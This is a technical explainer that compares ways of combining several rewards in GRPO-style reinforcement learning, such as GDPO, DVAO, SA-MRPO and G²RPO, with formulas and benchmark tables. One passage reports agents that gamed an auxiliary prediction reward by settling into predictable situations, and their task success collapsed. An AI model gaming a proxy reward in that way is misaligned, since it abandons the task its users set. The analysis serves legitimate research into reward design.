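
### How the weight cancels

In an earlier example where all the answers were wrong, cutting the format reward from 1 to 0.1 left the advantages unchanged. More generally, suppose every response in a group has the same accuracy reward $a$, and format reward $f_i$ has weight $w$. The advantage is then:

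$$A_i=\frac{(a+wf_i)-(a+w\bar f)}{w\,\sigma_f}=\frac{f_i-\bar f}{\sigma_f}$$

The weight $w$ drops out, so the same thing happens when all the answers are right.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation on agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points, and the agent also got a small reward at each step if it predicted its next observation better than the one before. Wang trained with this reward weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The collapsed agents had settled into situations they could predict almost perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

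A format reward is less dangerous than Wang's prediction reward because it stops varying once every response has the format. The prediction reward kept varying, so it kept producing large advantages whenever every attempt in a group failed.

### Normalizing each reward first

GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then takes a weighted sum. Finally, it normalizes these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger:

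$$A_i=w_{\text{acc}}\frac{r_{\text{acc},i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{acc}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{acc}})}+w_{\text{fmt}}\frac{r_{\text{fmt},i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{fmt}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{fmt}})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

CORA's formula for consistency matches GDPO's first two steps. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had also proposed normalizing each reward, after finding that GRPO favors whichever reward has the highest variance. The paper's tests covered translation and instruction following.

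The table recomputes the two-response example with equal weights, before the batch step.

| First response | Second response | Advantages from the total | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no tags | Wrong, tags | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Wrong, no tags | Correct, tags | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Wrong, tags | Correct, tags | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Correct, no tags | Wrong, tags | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

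A response that is better on both accuracy and format now has twice the advantage. The last row is unchanged because the accuracy and format advantages cancel. The same happens in any group where every response earns exactly one of the two points. Liu and colleagues present a group of three such responses as a case that GDPO can distinguish, but with equal weights, each response's two advantages still sum to zero. The later method *GD²PO* (2026) tries to avoid this by discarding responses whose rewards strongly conflict.

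GDPO does break the tie when responses earn one reward more often than the other. Suppose one of four responses is correct but has no tags, two are wrong with tags, and one is wrong without tags. With summed rewards, the first three get the same advantage, +0.58. GDPO gives the correct response +0.73 and the two wrong ones with tags +0.42.

GDPO also preserves the weights, because it applies them after dividing by each group's standard deviation. In a group where every answer is wrong, a format weight of 0.1 produces advantages a tenth as large as a weight of 1 would. The batch step multiplies every group's advantages by the same factor, so this group still has less influence than one with both right and wrong answers. The weight would cancel again only if accuracy did not vary within any group in the batch.

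### Accuracy with format

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a function and fills in its parameters. They trained two Qwen2.5 instruction models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard results in percent, averaged over five runs.

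| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without division by standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO improved both accuracy and format for both models, though the larger model's format gain was only 0.6 points. Part of the format gain may come from a change in effective weights, but that wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy. When the rewards are added together, correctness has more influence on the total because its range is six times that of format. GDPO puts the two on the same scale.

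### Accuracy with length

The mathematics experiment used a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and a length reward of 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on DeepScaleR problems, with 16 responses per problem. All results are percentages.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
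|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | None | 29.8 | 91.5 | 51.7 |
| | GRPO | 23.1 | 10.8 | 51.8 |
| | GDPO | 29.4 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7 | 71.3 | 71.8 |
| | GRPO | 54.6 | 2.5 | 70.6 |
| | GDPO | 56.9 | 0.1 | 70.9 |

Models trained with GDPO wrote fewer overlong responses than those trained with GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but their accuracy was higher in only ten, equal in one and lower in four. On AIME, the models were less accurate after training with either method than before, when they wrote much longer responses.

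With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO and GDPO both reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to information lost when the rewards are added, but the experiment doesn't establish this. By step 400, nearly every response met the length limit. When every response in a group meets it, the length reward cancels out under both GRPO and GDPO, and the advantages are identical until GDPO's batch step. The difference could therefore come from the few groups with an overlong response or from the batch step. Liu and colleagues didn't test GRPO with only the batch step added, though they found that GDPO sometimes failed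 to converge without it.

### Three simpler changes

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 do, prevents weights from canceling. It also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1, which give advantages of ±0.5, from totals of 0 and 2, which give ±1. But responses with equal totals still get equal advantages, and a reward with a wide range can outweigh the others. This may be why the small tool-calling model learned no format without the division. Ordinary GRPO would have amplified the format reward in groups where correctness didn't vary. That amplification hurt Wang's agents but probably helped this model learn the tags.

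Changing the weights breaks the tie between a correct response that misses the easier reward and a wrong one that earns it, but it may not change which reward training favors. When Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses rose only from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. Cancellation can't explain the small effect under GDPO, which preserves the weights. The model still earned the length reward at half weight because that reward was easy to earn.

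The third change is a gate that gives the easier reward only when the response also gets the harder one, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. The total is then 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer that is too long and 2 for a correct, short one. The next table shows how the gate and the weight affected the same model's average accuracy on the five benchmarks and its share of responses over 4,000 tokens, both in percent.

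| Length reward for | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Any answer | 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

The gate raised GDPO's accuracy by 1.6 points at full weight. GRPO gained 0.5 points from the lower weight alone and nothing from the gate alone. Together, the two raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, to within 0.6 points of GDPO. A developer who mostly cares about accuracy can therefore get much of the benefit without changing the algorithm, but the model will produce more long responses.

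For format, a gate has the drawback described earlier: the model gets no format signal from questions it can't solve.

The table below compares the rules for a binary accuracy reward and a binary format reward.

| Rule | Failure it avoids | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total without division by standard deviation | A small weight acting at full strength | Ties between equal totals |
| Total with more weight on accuracy | A correct response without tags tying with a wrong one with tags | A small weight acting at full strength when accuracy is constant |
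| Format reward for correct answers only | Reward for well-formatted wrong answers | No format signal when every answer is wrong |
| GDPO | Equal advantages for earning one reward and earning both; canceled weights | Large penalties for rare format errors |

Verma tried four variants of GDPO, and none beat adding gated rewards into a single total. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the correctness signal became too diluted. This explanation is plausible, since with equal weights correctness would be only one of five advantages in the sum. The other three variants are weaker evidence against GDPO, because they changed the method further and one ran out of memory.

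### When nearly every response has the format

GDPO can give format too much influence when the model already gets the format right almost every time. If a share $p$ of the group gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the gap between them after normalization is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap is 2 when half the responses earn the reward and 4.13 when 15 of 16 do.

Consider 16 responses, of which eight are correct, and only one, a correct response, lacks its tags.

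| Response | Advantage from the total | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, tags (seven) | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Correct, no tags (one) | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, tags (eight) | −0.88 | −0.74 |

When the rewards are simply added, the correct response without tags gets the same total as the wrong ones. GDPO breaks the tie, but it penalizes the correct response almost four times as much as each wrong one.

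*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a correction, SA-MRPO, which multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the batch's average reward as a share of the possible range and $\gamma$ controls the strength. With $\gamma=1$ and a batch with the same averages as this group, format's weight would fall to 1/16 and accuracy's to 1/2. Before the final normalization, the correct response without tags would then have an advantage of +0.26, and each wrong response −0.48.

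SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run per setting. It also produced more overlong responses in 10 of them, so part of the gain came from enforcing length less strictly.

### Later comparisons

The strongest independent support for GDPO comes from image captioning. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRLa*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with rewards for correct details, coverage and good writing. On DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training. It scored 52.0 after training with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, and 38.0 when they added the rewards before normalizing. The order was the same on two other captioning benchmarks. These rewards are continuous, so exact ties are rare, but very different captions can still have nearly equal totals.

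In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics. They trained Qwen3 base models with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The table gives average percentages over five benchmarks.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy reward only | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
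| Total of both rewards | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Separate advantages, no batch step | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

GDPO's accuracy fell far below that of the untrained models. Separate advantages without the batch step did about as well as the total, so the batch step seems to have caused the drop in this setup, although Liu and colleagues had found that it stabilized training. One possible reason is that the untrained models already met the length limit more than 90% of the time, so the few violations brought large penalties. The batch step could then have magnified these penalties when other advantages were small.

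Jiang and colleagues' own method weights each advantage by the reward's standard deviation in the group. Their formula simplifies to:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary weighted total, so responses with equal totals still tie, and the format weight still cancels when only format varies. In every row of the two-response table above, DVAO gives the same advantages as the total. DVAO mainly makes updates smaller when rewards conflict. Its success suggests that the information Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve matters less than the size of the updates.

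On tool calling, GDPO raised accuracy by 1.7 points over adding the rewards together for both of Jiang and colleagues' models. Its format compliance was 5.4 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model but 8.3 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter one. Having a format reward mattered more than how it was combined with the accuracy reward. With only an accuracy reward, the smaller model scored 36.6% and used the correct format 5.6% of the time. With both rewards added together, it scored 51.0% and used the format 60.5% of the time. The larger model scored 52.3% without ever using the correct format, so the benchmark evidently doesn't require it, and the smaller model's gain in accuracy probably didn't come only from making its answers readable.

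The ranking changed again when Wang and colleagues compared these methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with accuracy and length rewards. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 33.2% for GRPO, 42.6% for GDPO, 40.0% for DVAO and 49.9% for SA-MRPO. DVAO and SA-MRPO each came first in their developers' own tests, which is a reason to distrust any general ranking. Before this training, the model scored 47.8% with much longer responses, so GDPO beat GRPO mainly by losing less accuracy.

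### Format rewards in OpenVLThinkerV2

*OpenVLThinkerV2* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, GDPO and its own method, G²RPO, on a wide range of image tasks. All three runs started from Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B and used the same training data. The format reward required tags around the reasoning and the answer, and a separate structure reward checked task-specific output such as box coordinates.

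GDPO began with the highest format reward on the validation set but later settled below G²RPO. The structure reward followed the same pattern. GDPO's early lead is consistent with its design, which gives format more influence, but the curves don't show why it lost that lead.

G²RPO ranks the rewards and replaces them with the corresponding values from a normal distribution, which limits the effect of outliers. Responses with equal rewards still receive equal advantages, so G²RPO, like DVAO, doesn't separate different combinations with the same total, which is the problem GDPO was meant to solve. Both methods nevertheless did better than GDPO.

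On the 18 benchmarks, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on seven, lower on seven and the same on four. Its largest loss was on MathVision, where it scored 49.7% and GRPO scored 52.6%. Hu and colleagues' finished model, trained with G²RPO, beat both on all 18, but it also had task-specific controls on response length and on the randomness of its outputs. Without those controls, G²RPO averaged 64.8% on the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.1% for GRPO and 64.2% for GDPO.
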